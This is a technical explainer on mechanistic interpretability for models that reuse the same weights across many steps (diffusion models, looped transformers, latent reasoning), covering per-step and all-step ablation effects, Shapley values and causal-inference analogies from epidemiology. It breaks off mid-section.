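# Interpreting models whose computation unfolds over many iterative steps

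## Models that apply the same network many times

Most neural networks pass an input once through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. Some networks instead apply the same weights repeatedly, each time to the previous result. Image generators that start from noise work this way, as do language models that rerun a block of layers before producing a word. Language models that reason before answering do something similar, since each piece of reasoning becomes input to the next. A *step* is one pass of the repeated computation.

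Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside such systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Researchers usually study *components*, which are parts of the network that they can examine alone, such as a layer or a single neuron. Most of the standard tools were developed for networks in which each component runs only once, a simplification that is lost when the same network is applied repeatedly.

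### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise a little at a time. To train one in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) take a real image, pick a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, and mix in that much random noise. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and $t$, and returns $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, its estimate of the added noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate.

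Generation starts from pure noise and applies this update, a *denoising step*, until it arrives at a clean image $x_0$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the small noise variance added at level $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to that level. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$, except at the final step. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the first step subtracts about 2% of the predicted noise and the last about 1%, so it takes many runs of the network to produce the picture.

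```
noise -> [network, t=1000] -> [network, t=999] -> ... -> [network, t=1] -> image
```

Steps are numbered in descending order, so early steps have a high $t$. All 1,000 steps use the same weights, and the network also receives the step number as an input. A component may therefore act differently at $t=900$ than at $t=50$ because of the change in the image, the change in the step number, or both.

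Text-to-image models take a prompt as a further input, and they often run the network twice per step. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, work on one such model, Stable Diffusion v1.4. At each step it predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions to make the image follow the text more closely. The technique goes by the name of guidance. Fifty denoising steps then mean a hundred evaluations of the network. (Some language models write by denoising too, starting from masked or scrambled text.)

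### Looped transformers

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, then a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next.

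A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. If $e$ is the encoded input and $h_t$ the state after loop $t$, then

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, e)$$

where $F$ is the repeated block. Some designs put ordinary layers before the loop, to produce $e$, and others after it, to turn the last state into word scores. The literature calls these the prelude and the coda.

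```
text -> prelude -> e
h0 -> [F, e] -> h1 -> [F, e] -> h2 -> ... -> [F, e] -> coda -> next token
```

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), follows this plan closely. It has a two-layer prelude, a four-layer core that loops, and a two-layer coda. The initial state $h_0$ is random. At the start of each loop, a matrix maps the concatenated previous state and $e$ to a single vector of 5,280 numbers per token, which then passes through the core's four layers.

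Supplying $e$ again at every loop is called *input injection*. Geiping and colleagues justify it by comparison with gradient descent, which fits a function to data through many small corrections. Each correction is computed from the data, so a procedure that used the data only to set its starting point would have no basis for later corrections. With injection, the state can settle at a *fixed point*, which another loop leaves unchanged. Ideally, it reaches the same fixed point whatever random numbers the run began with.

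The number of loops in Huginn is adjustable. During training, it was drawn at random for each batch, with a mean of 32, and the error signal was sent back through only the last eight loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses 16 loops. Unlike a diffusion network, the core receives no step number, so any difference in a layer's behavior between loop 2 and loop 12 must come from the state it receives.

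*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, which loops its entire stack of layers. The 2.6-billion-parameter version runs 48 layers four times. It began as a copy of the 1.4-billion-parameter version with each of its 24 layers duplicated. Ouro has no prelude and no input injection. The first loop starts from the token vectors and every later loop receives only the previous loop's output, so the equation simplifies to $h_t = F(h_{t-1})$.

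Ouro and Huginn also differ in how training treats their intermediate states. Ouro's output head produces word scores after each of its four loops, and the training objective penalises errors in all of them. A small exit gate estimates the probability of stopping at each loop, and this probability weights the penalty. Every loop therefore has to end in a state that the output head can turn into a prediction, whereas Huginn's training requires this only once, after the coda.

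Both models run through all their looped layers before starting again, so a three-layer block looped twice runs in the order 1-2-3-1-2-3. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer to repeat each layer immediately, in the order 1-1-2-2-3-3, and one of their reasons bears directly on interpretation. When a 48-layer stack runs twice, the third layer is applied at depth 3 and again at depth 51. The states it receives at those depths have gone through very different amounts of processing, and the same weights may need to handle them differently. Gao and colleagues consider this a plausible concern, but say that earlier studies of depth in transformers do not establish that the demands on the layer actually conflict.

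### Written and latent reasoning

An ordinary language model can also apply the same network many times by writing a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps generated before its answer. Each new token comes from one full pass of the network, then joins the input for the next pass. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes in its definitions that one reasoning step may span many tokens. For written reasoning, the natural step to study is usually a sentence.

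*Latent reasoning* keeps the intermediate results as vectors. A simple version is Coconut, from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). In its latent mode, the model feeds back its last hidden state, the vector from which it would normally choose a word, as the next input, and training doesn't require these vectors to correspond to words.

```
written: question -> [model] -> word   -> [model] -> word   -> ... -> answer
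latent:  question -> [model] -> vector -> [model] -> vector -> ... -> answer
```

CODI, another latent design, learns its vectors from a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. The student model learns to give the right answer while matching the teacher's hidden states at chosen points (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

When a model reasons in written text, only the chosen token from each pass enters the text, although later passes can still attend to the stored internal states of earlier positions. Choosing a token also blocks gradients, the derivatives that training and many attribution methods rely on, whereas a Coconut vector lets them through. Coconut also differs from a looped transformer because each latent step adds a new position to the sequence and leaves the earlier ones in place, while a loop overwrites the state at existing positions.

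### The basic tools

*Activations* are the numbers a component produces on a particular input. They change with every prompt, unlike weights, which stay fixed after training. When a model processes "The capital of Peru is", the activation of one neuron might be high at "Peru" and near zero at "The".

The *residual stream* is the vector at each token position to which the layers add their outputs. In this view, which goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the stream after layer $\ell$ equals the original token vector plus everything that attention heads and MLPs have written so far. At the word "is", for example, the stream might hold the vector for "is" plus information about Peru that a head copied there. Huginn and Ouro also rescale the stream, so the sum has to be adjusted for those models.

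*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, to see what changes. If ablating one head makes "Lima" much less likely, the head was contributing to that answer. If nothing changes, the head may still have contributed, because another part of the network can supply the same information.

*Activation patching* copies an internal activation from one run into another. A researcher could run the model on the Peru prompt and on "The capital of Kenya is", then copy one layer's activation from the Kenya run into the Peru run. If $M$ measures how much higher the model scores "Lima" than "Nairobi", the effect of the patch is $M$ in the unpatched Peru run minus $M$ in the patched one.

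*Attribution* scores each component by its contribution to the output. Patching could supply the scores, but it needs a separate run for every component. A method that needs fewer runs multiplies the difference between the two runs' activations by the gradient of $M$. Edge attribution patching applies this method to the connections between components and, as Barez and colleagues explain, scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. The scores are linear approximations, which can be inaccurate where the network is strongly nonlinear. Attribution can also score training examples by how much they contributed to the model learning an answer.

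A *lens* translates an internal state into scores over output words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer, where "Lima" may already rank near the top. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe a Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how small changes to a state alter the model's final state, averages this effect over many prompts, and uses the average to carry the state forward before decoding it. A word in the readout shows that the information can be recovered at that point, but not that the model uses it.

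A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features from a dictionary of thousands. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one. Tinaz and colleagues apply SAEs to each location in a diffusion model's internal image, so a feature for apples can be active in the bottom right corner and inactive elsewhere.

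### One component, many places to look

In an ordinary transformer, an attention head runs once per token. Its function may be hard to work out, but it can be studied from the head's input and output at a single point in the computation. Huginn's core has four layers of 55 heads, or 220 in all. With 16 loops, these heads run 3,520 times per token, and each one receives 16 different versions of the state.

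The usual way to keep track is to draw the *unrolled graph*, with a separate copy of every component for each step at which it runs. For a looped block made of two layers, A and B, run three times with input injection, it looks like this:

```
input e --+------------+------------+
          |            |            |
          v            v            v
h0 -----> A1 -> B1 --> A2 -> B2 --> A3 -> B3 --> output
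```

The model stores two layers, but the graph has six, one for each time a layer runs. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call each execution of a layer a *virtual layer*. A1, A2 and A3 have the same weights and differ only in their inputs. Ouro-2.6B has 48 × 4 = 192 virtual layers, and Huginn at 16 loops has 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68.

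The drawing leaves out attention between tokens. In standard implementations, an attention head at loop 3 reads what earlier tokens produced at loop 3, so information in the unrolled graph also moves from token to token within each loop. The model has to store what the heads read separately for each loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of loops.

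Once unrolled, the network looks like an ordinary deep network, and existing tools can be applied to it with some care. Wang and Reid number Ouro's virtual layers as 48 × loop + layer, counting loops, layers and virtual layers from 0, and index their measurements by these numbers. Without such numbering, a standard script that records "the output of layer 10" overwrites its record at every loop and keeps only the last loop's output, without warning.

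After drawing the graph, the researcher still has to choose what to study. One option is to treat a component at each step as a separate object, so that a description of A1 need not apply to A3. This avoids assuming that the component does the same thing at every step, but the number of objects grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the analysis ignores the shared weights, even though they should make the model simpler to understand. The other option is to study the component itself, which requires combining evidence from every step. Averaging that evidence can suggest a role that the component never plays. For example, if a head raises the score of "Lima" by 2 at the first loop and lowers it by 2 at the third, its mean effect is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing.

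With most tools, researchers must choose whether to treat the repeated applications of a layer separately or together. A lens can use one translation for layer A or a different one for each of its applications, A1, A2 and A3. An SAE can learn its dictionary from one denoising step or from all of them mixed together. An ablation can target one step, so that later steps can still respond to the change, or every step at once, and the two can give different results. Only editing the weights removes the choice, because a change to A changes A1, A2 and A3 together.

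## Effects at one step, at every step, and why they do not add up

### Single-step, all-step and added-last effects

Suppose that a component runs at $T$ steps, and that $M$ measures some property of the output, such as the lead of "Lima" over "Nairobi". A researcher can ablate the component at any set of steps $u$ and leave it alone at the others. If $M(u)$ is the measure in that run and $M(\varnothing)$ the measure in the intact run, the effect of the component at those steps is

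$$E(u) = M(\varnothing) - M(u)$$

A positive value means that the component was raising the measure.

The *single-step effect* $E(\{t\})$ comes from ablating the component at step $t$ only, and the *all-step effect* $E(\text{all})$ from ablating it everywhere. It is also useful to know the effect of adding step $t$ last:

$$L(t) = E(\text{all}) - E(\text{all without } t)$$

This *added-last effect* compares a run where the component is missing at every step with one where it runs only at step $t$. So $L(t)$ is what the component contributes at step $t$ when it is missing at all other steps, while $E(\{t\})$ is what the model loses when the component is missing only at step $t$. If the steps contribute independently, the two are equal, and the single-step effects sum to the all-step effect.

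*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* measures the effect of a single step by setting its whole latent vector to zero, recomputing every later step from the altered history, and counting how often the final answer changes. The count does not show whether answers became right or wrong, so a step that usually corrects wrong answers can get the same score as one that usually makes right answers wrong.

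All these quantities depend on what the researcher replaces the component with. In a diffusion model, a component's average activation may be very different at $t=900$ and $t=50$. Its average over the whole run could then be an unusual value at both steps, and if the researcher used that average as the replacement, part of the measured effect would come from the unusual value.

### Total and direct effects

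Consider a state that is a single number. At each step it halves, and then the component adds $a_t$ to it:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + a_t, \qquad h_0 = 0, \qquad a = (4, 0, -1)$$

The state goes from 4 to 2 to 0, and the output is the last value, $h_3 = 0$. The 4 from the first step halves twice, so it contributes 1 to the output. The second step contributes nothing, and the third contributes $-1$. Each contribution equals that step's single-step effect. For example, without the 4 the output would be $-1$, so $E(\{1\}) = 0 - (-1) = 1$.

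The effects sum to 0, which is also the all-step effect, but their absolute values sum to 2, a pattern called *cancellation*. Ablating the component at every step would make it seem to do nothing. Comparing only the sizes of $a_1$ and $a_3$ would also be misleading, because $a_1$ is four times as large as $a_3$ but their effects on the output are equally large.

All of these are *total effects*, because the later states are free to change. Without the 4, $h_2$ falls from 2 to 0. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the total effect the easiest kind to interpret, define and estimate, and it is what an ordinary controlled experiment measures. A *direct effect* is the change that remains when we hold the intermediate variables fixed. If we remove the 4 but reset $h_2$ to its original value of 2, the output is 0 again, so the direct effect of step 1 is 0, because the early contribution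 could reach the output only through $h_2$.

Looped transformers have the same structure. When Huginn predicts the next token, each loop receives only the state and the fixed input $e$ from the loop before it. Resetting the whole state at loop 10 therefore erases any influence of loops 1 to 9 on that prediction. In Coconut, however, earlier latent vectors stay in the sequence, so an early vector can have a direct effect that bypasses the steps in between.

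Researchers can also freeze only the component's later outputs ($a_2$ and $a_3$ in the example), rather than the whole state, and let the state carry the change forward. The effect of step 1 is then 1 instead of 0. Researchers who report a direct effect need to specify what they held fixed.

The value at which researchers hold the later variables also matters. *Direct effect models* credits Robins, Greenland and Pearl with defining two kinds of direct effect, natural and controlled. For a natural direct effect, the later variables keep the values they had for the same individual without the intervention. In a network, these are the values from the intact run on the same prompt. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher sets the later variables to a chosen value for everyone, such as zero. Researchers can run a network on the same prompt with and without an intervention, whereas medical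 researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

Pearl points out that holding variables fixed cannot isolate an *indirect* effect in a nonlinear system. To measure one, the researcher can leave step $t$ intact and give the later steps the values they would have had without it. Direct and indirect effects measured this way may not add up to the total effect. Suppose the output is 1 if it receives both a component's own signal and a later step's response to that signal, and 0 otherwise. Losing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the direct and indirect effects are each 1. The total effect is also 1, because losing both lowers the output by the same amount.

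Direct effects can be larger than total effects. When researchers ablate part of an ordinary language model, later components often adjust and partly restore its behaviour, which is called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can then underestimate a component's importance. Some later components counteract an earlier one and do so less when it is ablated. If a head adds 2 to the score of "Lima" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5, the head's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.5.

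### Redundant steps and jointly necessary steps

In the halving example, the effects at least add up correctly, but often they don't. Suppose a component runs at three steps, and the output is 1 if the computation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under *redundancy*, the computation succeeds as long as the component runs at any one of the steps. Under *joint necessity*, the component has to run at all three. A third possibility is that any two steps are enough.

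| Steps ablated | Redundancy | Joint necessity | Any two suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries are values of $E(u)$. Under redundancy, every single-step effect is 0, even though the component is indispensable. Under joint necessity, the three single-step effects are each 1 and sum to 3, but the output can't fall by more than 1.

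Added-last effects show the reverse pattern. With redundancy, restoring the component at one step is enough to recover the output, so $L(t) = 1$ at every step. Under joint necessity, restoring it at one step doesn't help without the others, so $L(t) = 0$. The pair $(E(\{t\}), L(t))$ is therefore (0, 1) under redundancy and (1, 0) under joint necessity. If any two steps suffice but one does not, the pair is (0, 0), and the component would look idle to a researcher who didn't also know that the all-step effect is 1.

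Two kinds of redundancy can give identical values of $E(u)$. The component may write the same information at every step regardless of what is already there, or it may write it at step 1 and again at step 2 only if it is missing. The second mechanism is *re-derivation*, which Wang and Reid found in Ouro for single concepts deleted at one loop. A direct effect can distinguish the two. It is measured by ablating the component at step 1 and freezing its later outputs at their original values, while letting the state carry the change forward. The model's output survives if the later steps wrote the information anyway, but fails if they would have written it only in response to the loss, because the frozen outputs then do not contain it.

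Whether effects add also depends on the size of the intervention. Suppose the component runs at strength $x_t$ at step $t$, where 1 is normal and 0 is full ablation, and joint necessity takes the form $M = x_1x_2x_3$. Weakening the component by 1% at every step lowers $M$ by $1 - 0.99^3 \approx 0.0297$, very close to 0.03, the sum of the three single-step losses. Fully ablating it at every step lowers $M$ by 1, although the single-step losses sum to 3. Effects therefore add for very small changes, which is why methods for tracing training influence can split a gradient into one part per step.

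Gradients can miss redundancy, though. If $M = 1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$, weakening all three steps by 1% from full strength lowers $M$ by only one millionth, and the gradient at full strength is zero. Weakening the steps by several different amounts would show $M$ falling slowly at first and then quickly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* similarly argues that, in studies of self-repair, a full deletion is a single measurement, so it can't show whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion to the change in its input.

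*Accordion* (2026) tests whether effects add up in a trained language model. The model has 24 layers and can run each of layers 7 to 18 twice in a row. The researchers remove what a layer adds to the residual stream on its second run, recompute everything after it, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They use 1,800 documents of web text, mathematics and code. The losses below are in thousandths of a nat (a unit of prediction error) per token.

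| Second runs removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| Layers 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 |
| Layers 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
| Layers 9, 13, 17 | 12.15 | 12.19 |
| All twelve | 53.30 | 13.38 |

Removing neighbouring layers together has only 15–33% of the effect predicted by summing their individual effects. For layers spaced four apart, the figure is 96–103%, so their effects are nearly additive. Adding up the single-layer effects would overestimate the benefit of all the second runs by a factor of four.

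*Accordion* mentions self-repair as a reason to run the test, but self-repair would produce the opposite discrepancy. If neighbouring layers compensated for one another, removing them one at a time would hurt performance little and removing them together would hurt it a lot, as under redundancy. The measured pattern is closer to joint necessity. Training may explain part of it. The model learns to work with no second runs, or with only the first three, six or nine of them, but never with a single one missing from the middle. Removing only layer 8's second run gives the following layers a kind of input they never received in training, and some of the drop in performance could come from that. This can't be the full explanation, since removing 7, 8 and 9 together also produces an untrained arrangement. *Accordion* says that the discrepancy does not identify a mechanism. The experiment also compares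 second runs of different layers, so it doesn't show how the effects of one layer combine over many loops.

### Shapley values

One way to make the parts sum to the whole is to ablate cumulatively (first step 1, then steps 1 and 2, then all three) and credit each step with the extra loss. The credits always sum to $E(\text{all})$, but they depend on the order. If the steps are redundant, step 3 gets all the credit in this order, and step 1 gets it all in the reverse order.

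The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the credit over all possible orders. For step $t$ it is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{u \,\subseteq\, \text{all without } t} \frac{|u|!\,(T-|u|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl(E(u \cup \{t\}) - E(u)\bigr)$$

where $|u|$ is the number of steps in $u$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in $u$ come before $t$. Shapley values sum to $E(\text{all})$, treat interchangeable steps alike, and give zero to a step that never makes a difference.

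Three steps can be removed in six possible orders. Under redundancy, the output fails at the last removal, and each step comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Under joint necessity, the output fails at the first removal, and each step comes first in two orders, so the values are again 1/3. The result is the same if any two steps suffice. Three interchangeable steps with an all-step effect of 1 must get 1/3 each, so we cannot distinguish these cases by their Shapley values. For the halving example, the Shapley values are 1, 0 and $-1$, the same as the single-step effects.

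An extension, the pairwise interaction index, measures what two steps contribute jointly beyond their separate values. Computed from $E$, it is $+1/2$ for each pair under redundancy and $-1/2$ under joint necessity, so it distinguishes the two cases. It is 0 when any two of the three steps suffice, because the positive and negative interactions cancel.

Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, apply Shapley values to a looped model that chooses among fixed answers. They divide the benefit of looping among groups of tokens, not among loops, but their results show how much Shapley values can differ from simpler tests. On puzzles about the relative positions of objects, they let the loop update only certain tokens and freeze the rest at their state before the loop. Updating only the answer options gives none of the benefit.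 But the Shapley values assign about two thirds of the benefit to the story tokens and most of the rest to the options, because updating the options helps when the story tokens are updated too.

Berghaus and colleagues caution that such values measure dependence under a particular definition of absence, not a causal mechanism. Freezing some tokens while others advance creates combinations of states that the model never saw in training. The same problem would arise in a game whose players are steps, because most runs would switch the component on and off in patterns that never occur in normal use.

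Computing exact Shapley values also requires a run for every subset of steps, or $2^T$ runs per prompt for $T$ steps. That is 16 runs for four steps, 65,536 for sixteen, and about $10^{15}$ for a diffusion model with 50. Runs that agree on their first few steps can share that part of the computation, which reduces the work about eightfold for sixteen steps. When that is still too much computation, researchers have to sample orders of the steps at random and accept some error.

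### Choosing a summary

A study that measures a component at many steps usually has to summarize its measurements in fewer numbers. The next table shows the results of common summaries for the halving example (cancellation), redundancy and joint necessity. Run counts are per prompt and include the intact run where the calculation needs it.

| Summary | Question it answers | Runs | Cancellation | Redundancy | Joint necessity |
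|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of single-step effects | What is the net effect, if steps act independently? | $T+1$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Absolute sum | How strong are the single-step effects, whatever their direction? | $T+1$ | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Peak | How much can ablation at one step change? | $T+1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | What does ablation at a random step change on average? | $T+1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
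| Time window (steps 1–2 together) | What depends on the component in this part of the run? | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All-step effect | What depends on the component at all? | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Added-last effect | What can the component do at this step alone? | $T+1$ | 1, 0, −1 | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | How can the all-step effect be shared out? | $2^T$ | 1, 0, −1 | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

The mean is the signed sum divided by $T$, so positive and negative effects cancel in it too. Time windows take little compute and can reveal redundancy, but only if the window covers all the redundant steps. In the table, the window leaves step 3 intact, and step 3 is enough to produce the output.

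Noise can't cancel in absolute sums or peaks, so both come out above zero even when a component has no effect. Suppose a component has no effect at any of 50 denoising steps, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The absolute sum will average about 4 and the peak about 0.25. Researchers can estimate this floor by repeating the analysis on a component, or a random direction, that should have no effect. The result also depends on whether they average over prompts before or after taking absolute values. A step that raises the measure by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others scores 0 if they average first and 1 if they take absolute values first.

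Measuring the single-step, added-last and all-step effects takes $2T+2$ runs in total, or 34 for sixteen loops. For most purposes this seems a better use of computing time than exact Shapley values, since it distinguishes all the cases above with a tiny fraction of the runs. It can still miss interactions that appear only when an intermediate number of steps is missing.

Measuring one step and assuming the others are the same takes even less compute, but it is risky. *LoopPrune* (2026) tested this shortcut in looped diffusion transformers, with the aim of shrinking the model by deleting unimportant channels (individual units within a layer) from every loop at once. It took the quarter of channels that least affected the prediction at the first loop and compared them with the least important quarter at each later loop. The overlap was 28–32%, while a random choice would give 25%.

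The same shortcut also did badly at repairing the pruned model. Adjusting the remaining weights to suit only the first loop's inputs left a relative error of 0.27 to 0.36, depending on the loop, while adjusting them to suit the inputs from all loops kept the error between 0.25 and 0.27.

### Treatments that vary over time

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when people take a drug or breathe a pollutant for months or years. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and Robins, uses the example of HIV patients who may or may not receive antiretroviral drugs in each of 60 months, which allows $2^{60}$ fixed schedules. Comparing treatment with no treatment in month 10 gives the effect of that month's treatment, not of the therapy as a whole. The latter is "not uniquely defined" until the researcher names two complete schedules to compare, such as treatment in every month and treatment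 in none.

If months are steps and treatment is an active component, this is the problem of choosing $u$. The all-step effect compares "always" with "never", and a single-step effect compares "always" with "always except in month $t$". Doctors can also follow a *dynamic* strategy, in which treatment depends on the patient's condition, for example starting when the count of CD4 immune cells becomes low. The equivalent for a network would be to ablate a head only at loops where the state meets some condition.

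With so many possible schedules, statisticians need simplifying assumptions. One is that only the total dose matters, so any three months of treatment have the same effect, whether early or late, and each extra month adds the same amount. Averaging over a network's steps relies on a similar assumption. That assumption fails in the halving example because removing step 1 and removing step 3 have opposite effects. When steps are redundant or jointly necessary, it doesn't matter which ones are removed, but the effect isn't proportional to the number removed.

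Robins developed the modern approach in 1986 in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, which reanalyses deaths among copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so employment status predicts both death and later exposure. If past exposure also affects employment status, a standard analysis may underestimate the harm whether or not it adjusts for employment. Using his method, Robins found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, which the standard methods had failed to detect.

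Hernán and Robins show how this happens in an invented trial of 32,000 patients and two rounds of treatment, in which the drug has no effect on final health. Chance decides who gets the drug in the first round. In the second, patients with a low CD4 count are more likely to get it. Average final health is as follows:

| First round | CD4 count afterwards | Patients | Average final health |
|---|---|---|---|
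| No drug | High | 4,000 | 84 |
| No drug | Low | 12,000 | 52 |
| Drug | High | 8,000 | 76 |
| Drug | Low | 8,000 | 44 |

Within each row, getting the drug in the second round makes no difference. But a plain comparison gives 54.7 for patients treated in both rounds and 68.0 for those treated in neither, which makes the drug look harmful. Comparing only patients with the same CD4 count still gives a difference of $-8$ in each group. This comparison is unfair because the drug raises CD4 counts, so patients whose count is low despite taking it tend to have been sicker to begin with than untreated patients with the same count.

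Robins's solution, the *g-formula*, averages over the distribution of the intermediate variable that each schedule would produce. Half of the patients who take the drug in the first round have a high count afterwards, so "always treat" gives $0.5 \times 76 + 0.5 \times 44 = 60$. Only a quarter of those who do not take it have a high count, so "never treat" gives $0.25 \times 84 + 0.75 \times 52 = 60$. The difference is zero, as it should be. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) introduced an alternative that weights each patient based on how likely they were to receive the treatment they got.

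A researcher who ablates a component decides when it runs, so they don't need to correct for whatever normally makes it active. Studies that only observe the model do need to correct for this. For example, someone might compare prompts on which a head was active at loop 1 with prompts on which it wasn't, matching them on the state at loop 2 to make the comparison fair. But the head's activity affects that state, so matching on it can create a difference where none exists, as it did for the CD4 counts.

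Adjusting for CD4 count can also hide a real effect. A different drug that improved health only by raising CD4 counts would appear useless among patients with equal counts. The Oxford course notes *Time-varying confounding* explain that including the intermediate variable in a regression blocks the path that runs through it, while leaving it out fails to correct for its influence on later treatment. Hernán and Robins add that, even without the kind of unfair comparison in their trial, holding such a variable fixed gives at most the part of the effect that bypasses it.

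Freezing a network's later states has the same consequence, even in a perfectly controlled experiment. In the halving example, resetting $h_2$ removed step 1's contribution. The first steps of a long computation often matter only because of what later steps do with their results, so a method that holds later states fixed tends to attribute nearly all of the effect to the last few steps.

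## When a layer keeps its role from loop to loop

Averaging measurements over loops is safest when a layer does the same thing at every loop. Researchers can test this by comparing the states the layer receives, the tokens its heads attend to, or its effect on the answer across loops. Most of the evidence concerns states and attention patterns because they are easy to record during an ordinary run, while measuring effects requires interventions.

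### Layers that settle and layers that drift

Blayney and colleagues recorded four looped models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. The models were Huginn, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, the 770-million-parameter Parcae, and a small Llama model that other researchers had converted from an ordinary transformer into a looped one. All except Ouro use input injection.

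They ran each model for 128 loops, far more than in training, and measured how far the output of layer $\ell$ at loop $r$ was from the same layer's output at the last loop:

$$d_{\ell,r} = \lVert h_{\ell,r} - h_{\ell,128} \rVert$$

This distance must be zero at loop 128 in any model, so the useful comparison is how early it becomes small. It shrinks quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, but Ouro's state keeps drifting. Layers that settle reach different fixed points. The state after layer 1 is then the same at every loop, as is the state after layer 2, but the two states differ, so the block repeats the same cycle of states in each loop.

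Blayney and colleagues measured the difference between the attention patterns of every pair of virtual layers over eight loops, averaged over heads and prompts. A layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern at other loops. This held even for Ouro, though its patterns drift when it runs for longer.

They also gave each layer a *mixing score*, which measures how widely its heads spread their attention. If $H_i$ is the entropy of the attention from token $i$ to itself and the tokens before it, and $T$ is here the number of tokens, then

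$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{H_i}{\log i}$$

The fourth token's term is 0 if it attends to a single token, 0.5 if it divides its attention equally between two of the four available tokens, and 1 if it attends equally to all four. In the converted Llama, each layer's score soon becomes constant, so the same pattern of high and low scores across layers repeats at every loop.

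In ordinary transformers, early layers tend to mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the most useful summaries of the text, and late layers refine the next-word prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often go through these *stages of inference* within every loop. The correlation between a looped model's mixing profile and that of a comparable ordinary model was 0.89 for the converted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, but −0.24 for Huginn. The researchers attribute Huginn's result to its repeated rescaling of the residual stream, which prevents the very large activations that drive these stages in other models. Huginn's layers still settle, so a layer can keep a constant role that doesn't match any stage known from ordinary models.

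*From Growing to Looping* (2026) provides some causal evidence that roles repeat. It removed one layer's output from the input of later layers and measured how much those later layers' contributions changed. In every four-layer segment, one layer depended directly on most of the layers before it, so this gathering role recurs at regular intervals.

### Why the layers settle together

If a whole block reaches a fixed point, the state after each of its layers does too. Suppose a block has three layers, A, B and C, and running all three on a state $X$ returns $X$. Let $Y = A(X)$ be the state after A. Starting from $Y$, layers B and C return the state to $X$, and A then turns it into $Y$ again. So $Y$ is a fixed point of the loop that starts at B, and the same argument works for the state after B. Input injection doesn't affect the argument, because the injected input is the same at every loop.

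Attention then has to settle as well. A head computes its pattern from the states it receives, using the same weights at every loop, so identical states give identical patterns. Blayney and colleagues also prove a bound for states that are still changing slightly. If the state matrix $X_t$ that the layer receives at loop $t$ never exceeds size $B$, the head's vectors have length $d$, and $\kappa$ is the size of the product of its query and key matrices (the weights that determine which tokens it attends to), then

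$$\lVert \text{pattern}_t - \text{pattern}_{t-1} \rVert \le \frac{B\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert$$

Halving the change in the state halves the largest possible change in a head's attention pattern. But the pattern depends on only some of the information in the state, so it can stay constant while the rest changes. Stable attention therefore doesn't prove that the state has reached a fixed point.

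Whether the state settles at all depends partly on input injection. Blayney and colleagues separate the update into a linear part and a remainder:

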